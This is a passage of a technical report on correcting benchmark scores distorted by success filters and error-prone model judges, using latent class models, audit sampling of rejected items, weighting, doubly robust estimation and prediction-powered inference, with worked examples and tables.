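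Human mistakes also distort the measured error rates of a model judge, so correcting the judge with those rates reproduces the errors in the human labels. The judge in the 60% example truly accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If its mistakes were unrelated to those of these checkers, it would seem, measured against their labels, to accept 84% of right answers and 33% of wrong ones. With those rates, the formula corrects the 60% pass rate to 52.5%, the rate the human checkers would have reported.

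The extended correction needs the human error rates, which researchers can measure on a smaller set of carefully reviewed answers. It also assumes that, among right answers and among wrong answers, the judge is no more likely to err when the human does. That assumption fails if the same misleading answer fools both, or if the human sees the judge's verdict before deciding. In either case, the judge looks more accurate than it is. If the human error rates are unknown, one human label per answer is not enough to determine the true rate.

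### Estimating error rates without a gold standard

Latent class models estimate judges' error rates without any trusted labels. The "latent class" is the unobserved truth about each item. Dawid and Skene published an influential version in 1979.

The method relies on patterns of agreement. Suppose three judges each accept or reject every label, and let t now be the share of labels that are correct. The usual assumption is conditional independence: once the truth about a label is fixed, one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely. The chance that all three accept is then:

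t × s1s2s3 + (1 − t) × f1f2f3

The other seven patterns of acceptance and rejection have similar formulas. The seven unknowns are t and the values of s and f for each of the three judges. The eight observed frequencies must add up to one, so they give seven independent equations, which are usually enough to find the unknowns. Researchers must also assume that the judges do better than chance, because swapping "correct" and "wrong" throughout would fit the frequencies equally well.

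Judges who share errors can agree unanimously on a wrong label. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 items, 800 labels are correct and 200 are wrong. Each of three judges accepts all 800 correct labels and 100 of the wrong ones. The table compares judges who err independently with judges who all accept the same 100 wrong labels.

| Judges who accept the label | Items if errors are independent | Items if errors are shared |
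|---|---|---|
| All three | 825 | 900 |
| Two | 75 | 0 |
| One | 75 | 0 |
| None | 25 | 100 |

In the independent case, the judges' disagreements allow a latent class model to estimate correctly that 80% of the labels are correct and that each judge accepts half of the wrong ones. With shared errors, the judges never disagree, so the same model estimates that 90% of the labels are correct and that the judges never err. Although the judges make the same number of mistakes in both cases, 3% of the items that all three accept have wrong labels in the independent case, compared with 11% in the shared case.

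Real judges share errors. In Jain and colleagues' study, all 14 models caught the same 2% of the invalid feedback. If their errors had been independent, all 14 would have caught only about one piece in 6,000, even if every model had been as strict as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Asking one model many times

Developers sometimes ask the same model repeatedly instead of using several judges. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested how much this repetition helps. Seven models judged whether answers to 250 reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer, ten times per question under each of three prompts. One prompt withheld the reference answer, so the model had to solve the problem itself.

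The formula that reduced Kohli's nine judges to 2.18 effective votes also applies to repeated judgments. On the 150 easier questions, ten judgments from the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, because a model that made a mistake usually repeated it. With the correlations in that set, even unlimited repeats would be worth no more than two independent judgments.

An ordinary latent class model counts this consistency as evidence of accuracy. Suppose an AI model accepts 20% of wrong answers. The latent class model assumes that every wrong answer has the same 20% chance of passing each time, so one would pass ten times in a row only about once in ten million cases. Ten acceptances therefore count as near-certain proof that an answer is right. But the AI model may accept a fifth of the wrong answers almost every time and reject the others almost every time.

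Zhang and Martinez replace the fixed 20% with a chance of acceptance that varies by answer. Their beta-binomial model draws each answer's chance from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. One extra parameter describes how strongly repeated judgments of the same answer are correlated. Estimating it generally requires at least five judgments per item, compared with three for the ordinary model.

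They compared both methods with human labels in 42 settings, one for each combination of model, prompt and question set. The ordinary method underestimated the model's total error rate in all 42, and none of its 95% intervals for the share of wrong answers accepted contained the true value. On the easier questions, 19 of the 21 beta-binomial intervals contained it, but they were on average 53 percentage points wide, too wide to give a precise estimate.

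The beta-binomial model also works poorly when repeated judgments are almost identical. In simulations with a true total error rate of 25% and a correlation of 0.9, it underestimated the error rate by about 19 points, nearly as much as the ordinary method. In the extreme case, every repeat gives the same verdict, so the data look the same whether the judge is perfect or always repeats its mistakes.

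The method also needs the model to accept right answers much more often than wrong ones. The difference between the two acceptance rates, s − f, is the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula.

| Acceptance gap, s − f | Settings | Average error in the estimated share of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 14 | 33.5 points |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 5 | 12.0 points |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 13 | 4.6 points |
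| Above 0.8 | 10 | 2.7 points |

Having people label 10% of the items cut the average error in the estimated overall rate from 12.2 points to 2.7 in the settings with a positive gap. The true benefit is probably smaller, because the researchers chose the labelled items to have the same mix of right and wrong answers as the full set. The labels did not help the method tell which of the other items were right. Benchmark developers might therefore use this approach to estimate how many wrong labels survived screening, but they would still need another way to find them.

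### Error rates on retained and rejected items

A correction works only if the judge has the same error rates on the items used to measure those rates as on the items where researchers apply the correction. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains accurate when the share of right answers differs between the two sets, as long as s and f stay the same.

The Begg–Greenes correction would give a wrong result in that case, because it requires each verdict to be right equally often in both sets. Suppose people measure the judge from the 60% example on a set where 75% of the answers are right, and find that 90% of the answers it accepts and 30% of those it rejects are right. Applying these two figures to a model with a 60% pass rate gives an accuracy of 66%, but the model's true accuracy is 50%.

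A success filter can violate the Rogan–Gladen assumption too, because it sorts items by how hard they are for a model. Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench on the idea that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell right answers to it from wrong ones. GPT-4o did only slightly better than chance on the benchmark, though wrong answer keys may account for some of its failures. If the idea is right, a judge should err more often on the items that the filter rejected.

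Zhang and Martinez's results are consistent with this. When the prompt did not include the reference answer, all seven models accepted right answers more often than wrong ones on the easier questions, but none did on the harder questions with the same prompt.

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on retained items, but 70% and 50% on rejected items. It passes 55% of a tested model's answers to the rejected items. Correcting that figure with the judge's error rates on retained items gives an accuracy of 42%, while the correct rates, those for rejected items, give 25%. To use a model judge on rejected items, researchers therefore need human labels for some of those items as well.

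## Estimating the distortion from a sample of rejected items

Developers can estimate how far a success filter has moved a score by checking a random sample of the items it rejected. Experts decide which sampled items are valid, and the tested model attempts those. Each item in the sample then stands for several rejected items that nobody checked. Every step is standard in survey sampling or medical statistics, but no published study appears to have applied the whole procedure to a screened benchmark.

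### Drawing and checking the sample

The procedure depends on records that developers often throw away. They need to keep every candidate item with its screening result, including how many attempts the reference model had, how many succeeded and, if the item was dropped, why. They can then draw a random audit sample from the rejected items, with a known chance of selection for each, because items chosen for looking interesting cannot represent the rest.

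Audits often cover only the items that survived screening. *VIRA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark about videos of online tutoring, used models to check whether each question had enough evidence behind it, which removed 34.4% of candidates. Three experts then reviewed 360 of the surviving questions and removed four. This is good evidence that few bad questions survived, but it doesn't show how many good ones the models removed. *LG-Bench* (2026), a life sciences benchmark, has the same limitation. A committee of models rejected 2,653 candidates, about 20%, and experts later rejected another 397, only 47 of them for logical or factual errors. *LG-Bench* takes the 47 as a sign that the committee worked well, but the figure could have been the same if the committee had also rejected a thousand sound questions.

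Checking only the rejected items would also be a mistake, because the filter may have kept unusable ones. For *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a rule removed 6,113 questions that referred to a missing figure. A later review of all 148 subjects found another 2,180 unusable questions. Most of these also needed a figure but did not mention it in words the rule could match.

*DatBench* (2026), a collection of tests for models that read images, comes closer to a proper audit. A judge model examined the questions that every model failed, and the developers removed only those it found ambiguous, mislabelled or too low in resolution. In one set of questions about charts, all the models failed the same 693 questions, of which the judge rejected 335 and accepted 358. A success filter would have discarded all 693. The judge can err, so 358 is not a reliable count of the valid questions.

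The experts who check validity should not know how the reference model answered or whether the filter kept the item. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, found some evidence that such information can influence judgments. A person read 200 job advertisements to decide which were remote, once with the salary visible and once with it hidden. The relationship between pay and the person's decisions was about three times as steep when the salary was visible, although the sample was too small to be sure of the difference. Farahat also recommends two independent readers, a written rule for settling their disagreements, and a separate category for cases the rule cannot settle.

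### The 1,000-candidate example

In an invented example, developers screen 1,000 candidate items and keep 700, all of them valid. The tested model gets 630 of the 700 right, so its reported score is 90%. Auditors draw 60 of the 300 rejected items at random. Experts find that 40 of the 60 are valid, and the tested model gets 16 of those 40 right.

Each rejected item had a one-in-five chance of entering the audit, so each audited item counts as five.

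| Result | Items in the audit | Weight | Estimate for all 300 rejected items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, model right | 16 | 5 | 80 |
| Valid, model wrong | 24 | 5 | 120 |
| Invalid | 20 | 5 | 100 |

The pool therefore contains about 900 valid items, 700 retained and 200 rejected. The corrected score is:

(630 + 80) / (700 + 200) = 78.9%

The filter raised the score by 11.1 points. The earlier formula for selection bias gives the same answer. It multiplies the share of valid items that the filter rejected (200 of 900) by the gap in the model's accuracy between retained and rejected items (50 points).

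Undecided items add some uncertainty. Suppose the experts could not settle five of the 20 items in the bottom row, and the model failed all five. Counting them as valid would lower the corrected score to 76.8%, so the auditors should report both figures.

Developers can reuse the experts' work for every model the benchmark tests. To correct another model's score, they only have to run that model on the same 40 valid items.

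### How precise the estimate is

A different random sample of 60 would have given a slightly different score. To find out how different, give each audited item a number d that measures its pull on the corrected score. An invalid item has no pull, so d is 0. For a valid item, d is the model's result, 1 or 0, minus the corrected score:

- valid and right: d = 1 − 0.789 = 0.211
- valid and wrong: d = 0 − 0.789 = −0.789
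- invalid: d = 0

The standard deviation of the 60 values is 0.444, so the standard error of their mean is 0.444/√60, or 0.057. The mean applies to 300 rejected items, while the score is a share of 900 valid ones, so the standard error of the score is a third of this:

(300/900) × 0.444/√60 = 0.019

The standard error of 1.9 points is slightly too large, because its formula assumes an unlimited supply of rejected items and the auditors have checked 60 of the 300. Multiplying by the finite-population correction, √(1 − 60/300), reduces it to 1.7 points. The 95% interval for the corrected score runs from about 75.5% to 82.2%, which puts the distortion between about 8 and 14 points.

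The standard error of 1.7 points applies to these 1,000 candidates. If the candidates are a random sample from a wider class of tasks and the developers want to describe that class, the standard error rises to about 2.2 points.

The next table shows how the precision would change with audit size if the shares of valid items and right answers stayed the same.

| Rejected items audited | Standard error | 95% margin |
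|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.7 points | ±7.3 points |
| 30 | 2.6 points | ±5.0 points |
| 60 | 1.7 points | ±3.3 points |
| 120 | 1.0 point | ±2.0 points |
| 240 | 0.4 points | ±0.8 points |

Adding more candidates to the pool doesn't reduce the standard error from the audit. With 10,000 candidates and the same 60 checks, it would still be 1.9 points. Farahat makes the same point about research that uses a language model to label data, where labeling more records can't bring the uncertainty below the floor set by the audit.

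### Weighting, imputation and doubly robust estimation

The calculation in the example is inverse probability weighting. Each checked item gets a weight w, which is 1 divided by its chance of a check. The retained items have a weight of 1, because the tested model attempted all of them, and the audited rejects have a weight of 5. If v is 1 for a valid item and 0 for an invalid one, and y is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, the corrected score is:

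Σwvy / Σwv

The sums run over all the checked items. The method works if every item had some chance of being checked and the weights reflect the true chances. Auditors who draw the sample themselves know those chances. In medicine, researchers usually estimate them from records of which patients doctors chose to check, and wrong estimates bias the result.

Multiple imputation, which Day and colleagues used for PROSTAGRAM, instead fills in the missing results. Here, a statistical model fitted to the 60 audited items would estimate how validity and accuracy depend on recorded features, such as the topic or how many times the reference model succeeded. It would then be used to draw results repeatedly for the other 240 rejected items, and the variation between repeats would contribute to the standard error. With no useful features, the model would count about 160 of the 240 as valid and 64 as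 answered correctly, which again gives 78.9%. The method assumes that the statistical model is correct and that the audited items resemble unaudited ones with the same recorded features.

Doubly robust estimation combines the two. It predicts the result for every rejected item, then uses the audited items to measure how wrong the predictions are:

estimated total = sum of all predictions + weighted sum of (actual result − prediction)

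The right-hand sum covers only the audited items. The estimate is sound if either the predictions or the weights are right. If the predictions are right on average, the differences cancel out even when the weights are wrong, and correct weights let the differences remove any error in the predictions. Alonzo describes a 2005 comparison by Alonzo and Pepe that showed this for medical tests. A wrong model of who was checked biased the weighting estimates, and a wrong model of the disease biased the imputation estimates, but the doubly robust estimate stayed unbiased as long as one of the two models was right.

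| Method | Treatment of the 240 unchecked rejects | What must be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability weighting | Each checked reject stands for five | The chance of a check |
| Multiple imputation | A statistical model fills in their results many times | The statistical model |
| Doubly robust estimation | Predictions for all, adjusted by the weighted errors on checked rejects | Either the chances or the predictions |

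Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, points out that a planned audit removes most of the risk. Because the researchers set the probability of a check, the doubly robust estimate is valid even if the predictions are poor. Better predictions reduce its standard error.

### Tests on simulated medical studies

Simulations show how these corrections behave when the true answer is known. *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) simulated studies in which doctors checked 80% of the patients who tested positive and 40% of those who tested negative. It tried established methods and a new one, the inverse probability bootstrap, which repeatedly draws samples from the checked patients, favouring those with larger weights, and averages the results. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability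 resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) added a version that draws as many patients as the whole study contained.

They ran 500 simulated studies for each setting. The table gives the errors in estimated sensitivity, in percentage points, for two settings with 200 patients and a true specificity of 90%. In one, 40% of patients have the disease and the test detects 60% of them. In the other, 10% have it and the test detects 90% of them.

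| Method | Bias, common disease | Standard error, common disease | Bias, rare disease | Standard error, rare disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every patient checked | +0.3 | 5.5 | −2.6 | 6.2 |
| No correction | +15.4 | 6.1 | +0.5 | 5.1 |
| Begg–Greenes or inverse weighting | +0.8 | 7.5 | −7.0 | 7.9 |
| Multiple imputation | +0.5 | 7.6 | −12.3 | 8.7 |
| Inverse probability bootstrap | +0.5 | 11.8 | −7.1 | 15.8 |
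| Scaled resampling | +1.0 | 9.4 | −6.9 | 11.2 |

For the common disease, every correction removes nearly all of a 15-point bias but increases the standard error. Begg–Greenes and inverse weighting give identical results here because both use only the test result. The resampling methods are less precise than either, so inverse weighting is the natural choice for a single score.

Almost all of the 7-point bias in the rare-disease results comes from a selection filter in the simulation itself. Arifin and Yusof discarded any simulated study with an empty cell in its table of results, including those where doctors had checked no diseased patient with a negative test. A simulated study of the rare disease has about 18 diseased patients who test positive and two who test negative, and doctors check an average of 0.8 of those two. Among studies with at least one such check, the average is about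 1.45. The method counts each checked patient as 2.5, so it estimates 3.6 missed patients instead of two. The resulting sensitivity is about 83%, matching the simulation. The discarding rule also explains why the estimates were too low even when every patient was checked. The uncorrected figure looks accurate only because this error happens to cancel the usual overestimate.

With 1,000 patients, few simulated studies had an empty cell. The bias for the rare disease fell to 0.1 points with Begg–Greenes and 1.3 points with multiple imputation. Benchmark auditors should therefore be wary of imputation when they expect only a few valid items among the rejects.

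Checking only a few cases also leaves wide intervals in real data. In a study that used light to look for breast cancer, doctors checked 88 of 900 patients. The uncorrected sensitivity was 78.8%, and the Begg–Greenes correction lowered it to 29.2%, with a 95% interval from 13% to 45%.

### Adding cheap labels from a model

A judge model can check whether all 300 rejected items are valid for little money, but it makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of human labels to correct for errors in a large number of model labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) proved in *Prediction-Powered Inference* that the method's confidence intervals are valid without any assumption about the model that produces the labels.

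Suppose the tested model attempts all 300 rejected items and a judge accepts 230 of them as valid, 90 of which the tested model gets right. Trusting the judge would give a score of 720 out of 930, or 77.4%. But on the 60 audited items, the judge accepts 46 and the experts only 40. That difference of 6 scales up to 30 across all 300 items, so the estimate for valid rejects falls from 230 to 200. Among the audited items that the tested model gets right, the judge accepts 18 and the experts 16, so the estimate for right answers falls from 90 to 80. The corrected score is again 78.9%.

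Using the judge makes the estimate more precise. If the judge and the experts disagree on eight of the 60 items (the judge accepts seven that the experts reject and rejects one they accept), the standard error falls from 1.7 points to about 1.0. Without the judge, the auditors would need to check about 130 items to get the same precision.

This has the same form as the doubly robust estimate, with the judge supplying the predictions. It avoids the main weakness of the Rogan–Gladen correction, because the experts measure the judge's mistakes on a random sample of the rejected items themselves.

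*PPI++* (2023) notes that when the predictions (here, the judge's) are inaccurate, the original method can give wider intervals than the human labels alone. The revised method adjusts the weight given to the predictions so that inaccurate ones have little influence.

By Kim's formula, a study that would need n* human ratings without a judge needs at least n*(1 − ρ²) with one, where ρ is the correlation between the human ratings and those predicted from the judge. For a study that would otherwise need 200 human ratings, a judge with ρ² = 0.7 and 2,000 model ratings cuts the number to 65. With a weak judge (ρ² = 0.1), a study that would otherwise need 100 human ratings still needs 95 with 200 model ratings and 92 with 400. Researchers have to estimate ρ² from a pilot study, and if the estimate is too high, the main study will be too small.

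The human labels must come from a random sample of the items in question. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, simulated studies in which human raters were more likely to skip some texts than others. Intervals from standard prediction-powered methods often missed the true average rating, while a doubly robust method that modelled the skipping remained reliable under stronger selection. Auditors should also fix their sampling plan in advance. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work of this kind assumes that the choice of items to label does not depend on earlier results, although newer methods can allow for such dependence.

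### Weighting by repeated reference runs

Developers can correct part of the distortion without human labels if the reference model sometimes solves an item and sometimes fails it. They weight each kept item by 1/p, where p is the chance that the filter keeps it, so an item like the invoice task, with a p of 0.2, counts as five items.

The invented pool from earlier has 500 easy tasks and 500 hard ones. A filter that allows one attempt keeps 450 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and the reported score is 79.1%. Weighting the easy tasks by 1/0.9 and the hard ones by 5 restores 500 of each, and the score falls to 60%, the correct score for the full pool.

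Now add 250 valid tasks that the reference model never solves, of which the tested model passes 10%. The true score over all 1,250 tasks is 50%, but the filter keeps none of the new tasks, so weighting cannot account for them and the estimate stays at 60%. This violates positivity, and only an audit of the rejected items could reveal the 10-point overestimate.

Items that the reference model solves very rarely are almost as bad. If 100 tasks each have a 1% chance of being kept, there is a 37% chance that the filter keeps none. If it keeps one, that task gets a weight of 100 and can dominate the score.

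Developers also have to estimate p, and they should use fresh runs, because the success that got an item through the filter may have been luck. Even 20 fresh runs may not be enough, since a model that solves an item 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing all 20, which would leave the item's weight undefined. The method is most useful for items that the reference model solves fairly often, and an audit can cover the rest.

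### When the rejected items are gone

If the developers have deleted the rejected items but know how many there were, they can still calculate the lowest and highest possible scores. In the 1,000-candidate example, both extremes occur when all 300 rejected items are valid. The score is 63% if the model would fail all of them and 93% if it would pass all of them. The audit of 60 items narrows this 30-point range to about 7 points.

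Sensitivity analysis replaces the missing facts with a range of assumptions. Readers can then decide which ones they find plausible.

| Valid items among the 300 rejects | Model passes none of them | Passes 20% | Passes 40% | Passes 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78.8% | 81.3% | 83.8% | 86.3% |
| 200 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 78.9% | 83.3% |
| 300 | 63.0% | 69.0% | 75.0% | 81.0% |

The same calculation can test a developer's claim that the model solves at least 80% of all valid tasks. With 100 valid rejects, the claim holds if the model would pass at least 10% of them. With 200, it would have to pass 45%, and with 300, about 57%. A reader who thinks the filter rejected many valid items therefore has reason to doubt the claim.

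Medical researchers use the same approach when they doubt that the unchecked patients resemble the checked ones. Alonzo describes a method by Kosinski and Barnhart that plots every combination of sensitivity and specificity the data allow. In the heart study where 409 of 487 patients had no angiography, sensitivity could be anywhere from 10% to 83%. Even so, the plot ruled out the uncorrected results, a sensitivity of 74.1% and a specificity of 65.0%, because that sensitivity is possible only if the specificity is at least 91%. A benchmark's reported score is harder to rule out. In the 1,000-candidate example, the reported 90% would be correct if all the rejected items were broken.

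If the number of rejected items is also missing, as with *ActBench*, readers cannot calculate even the outer limits of the distortion. Developers who wrote their items with a script or a model may still be able to generate a new pool, screen it by the same rule and audit the rejected items. The result would apply to the old benchmark only if neither the generator nor the reference model had changed.

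### The cost of finding rare errors

Sixty checks were enough in the example because two thirds of the rejected items were valid. Rare errors take far more checks to measure. If auditors check n random items and find no errors, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/n.

The corrected score assumes that all 700 retained items are valid. If experts checked 60 of them and found no faults, as many as 5%, or 35 items, could still be faulty. Removing 35 faulty items would lower the corrected score to 78.0% if the model had passed all of them and raise it to 82.1% if it had failed all of them. Lowering the 5% limit to 1% would require checking about 300 items and finding no faults.

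Farahat's study shows how checking only one group can miss a large error. A language model labelled 35,618 job advertisements as remote or not. About 95% of those it labelled remote were remote according to their text, so a check of these alone would have found little wrong. But the model missed 55% of the jobs that employers had marked as remote, and the missed jobs paid more than the ones it identified. As a result, the estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs was nearly 40% too small.

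Looking for missed remote jobs took a lot of work. About 28,500 advertisements had neither a remote label nor an obvious keyword. Farahat audited 336 of them and found no remote jobs, which put the rate below 0.9%. An earlier, smaller sample could not rule out a rate of up to 3.3%, which would have substantially changed one of the main estimates.

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, proves a related limit for calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. When the number of labelled items times the model's error rate is below about 1, no method can detect poor calibration, because the sample will probably contain very few errors. Accuracy is easier to measure than calibration, but a small sample can still miss rare faults. If a fault affects 1 item in 100, a random sample of 50 items has a 61% chance of containing no example of it.

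Auditors can reduce the number of checks they need by sorting the rejected items into groups and checking more items from groups that are large or hard to predict. Neyman allocation makes the number of checks in each group proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its results. Suppose 100 of the 300 rejects crashed during screening and are nearly all broken, so their results have a standard deviation of 0.2. The other 200 gave a wrong answer, and their results have a standard deviation of 0.5. The rule assigns 10 of the 60 checks to the crashed items and 50 to the others. In the estimate, each checked item then counts as 10 rejects in the first group and 4 in the second.

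The standard deviations come from a pilot sample. If the sample contains no valid items from some group, Farahat advises against assuming the group has none, and instead uses the 3/n limit to decide how many more to check. Varying the rate of human checks between groups may save little. In Kim's examples with two groups, it reduced the total by at most 12.9%, and by barely 2% when the judge was only somewhat better on one group than on the other.

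### Proving that a task is feasible without a model

Some developers can avoid the problem by proving that a task has a solution instead of requiring a model to complete it. Rana and Ivanov (2026) did this in *Anchor* for ERP-Bench, a set of 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, a program that companies use to manage orders, stock and production. A typical task is to fill customers' orders on time at the lowest cost.

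They first write each type of task as a mathematical problem with decisions, rules and a goal. A program called a solver then looks for the best solution. If it finds one and proves that it is the best, they use the same mathematical description to generate the instructions, starting data, reference solution and tests. This makes the tests less likely to check for something the instructions leave out. The tests accept any final state that meets the rules and matches the best possible result, so an agent doesn't have to copy the solver's choices.

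Rana and Ivanov checked the tests for all 300 tasks by running the reference solution and an agent that did nothing. The reference solution received full marks on every task, and the inactive agent scored zero on every task. The AI agents they tested reached a fully optimal result in only 17.4% of trials. A filter that kept only tasks a model had solved could therefore have discarded many tasks that the reference solution had shown to be feasible.

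A solver can still introduce its own selection bias. Anchor rejected 732 proposed tasks, 275 after quick preliminary checks and 457 because the solver ran out of time. A timeout does not prove that a task is impossible, so some of the 457 may have been feasible but hard for the solver. The rejections were spread almost evenly across the three difficulty levels (253 easy, 243 medium and 236 hard), which is somewhat reassuring, but the breakdown does not separate timeouts from the other rejections. Developers could give a random sample of the timed-out tasks much more computing time to see how many have solutions.

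The proof also covers only the mathematical description. If that description misstates a business rule, or the instructions express it badly, the task can be faulty even if the solver finds an answer. Experts in the software therefore reviewed early versions of the tasks. The approach suits scheduling, purchasing and similar work with explicit rules, but few people could express what makes a legal memo good as a constraint program.

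### What a benchmark should publish

Some benchmarks already publish part of the record an audit needs. *OpenTWBench* lists the questions it withdrew. *PIPE-Cypher* (2026), a system that generates tests of database queries, counts its rejected candidates by reason. It dropped 1,366 as duplicates or to keep the set varied, and 486 because the query returned nothing. A judge model rejected 67 for their meaning. Counts like these let auditors skip the duplicates and concentrate on rejections that might have removed valid hard items.

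A benchmark that uses a success filter should publish:

- the kinds of task that the score is meant to cover
- the retention rule, with the reference model's version, tools and number of attempts
- the number of candidates removed at each stage, and the reasons
- the rejected items and their screening results, or a way for outside auditors to examine them in private
- the size of the audit, each item's chance of selection, and how many items were valid, invalid or undecided
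- each tested model's score on the retained items, its score on the valid audited rejects, and the corrected score with its 95% interval
- if there was no audit, the lowest and highest scores that the rejected items allow
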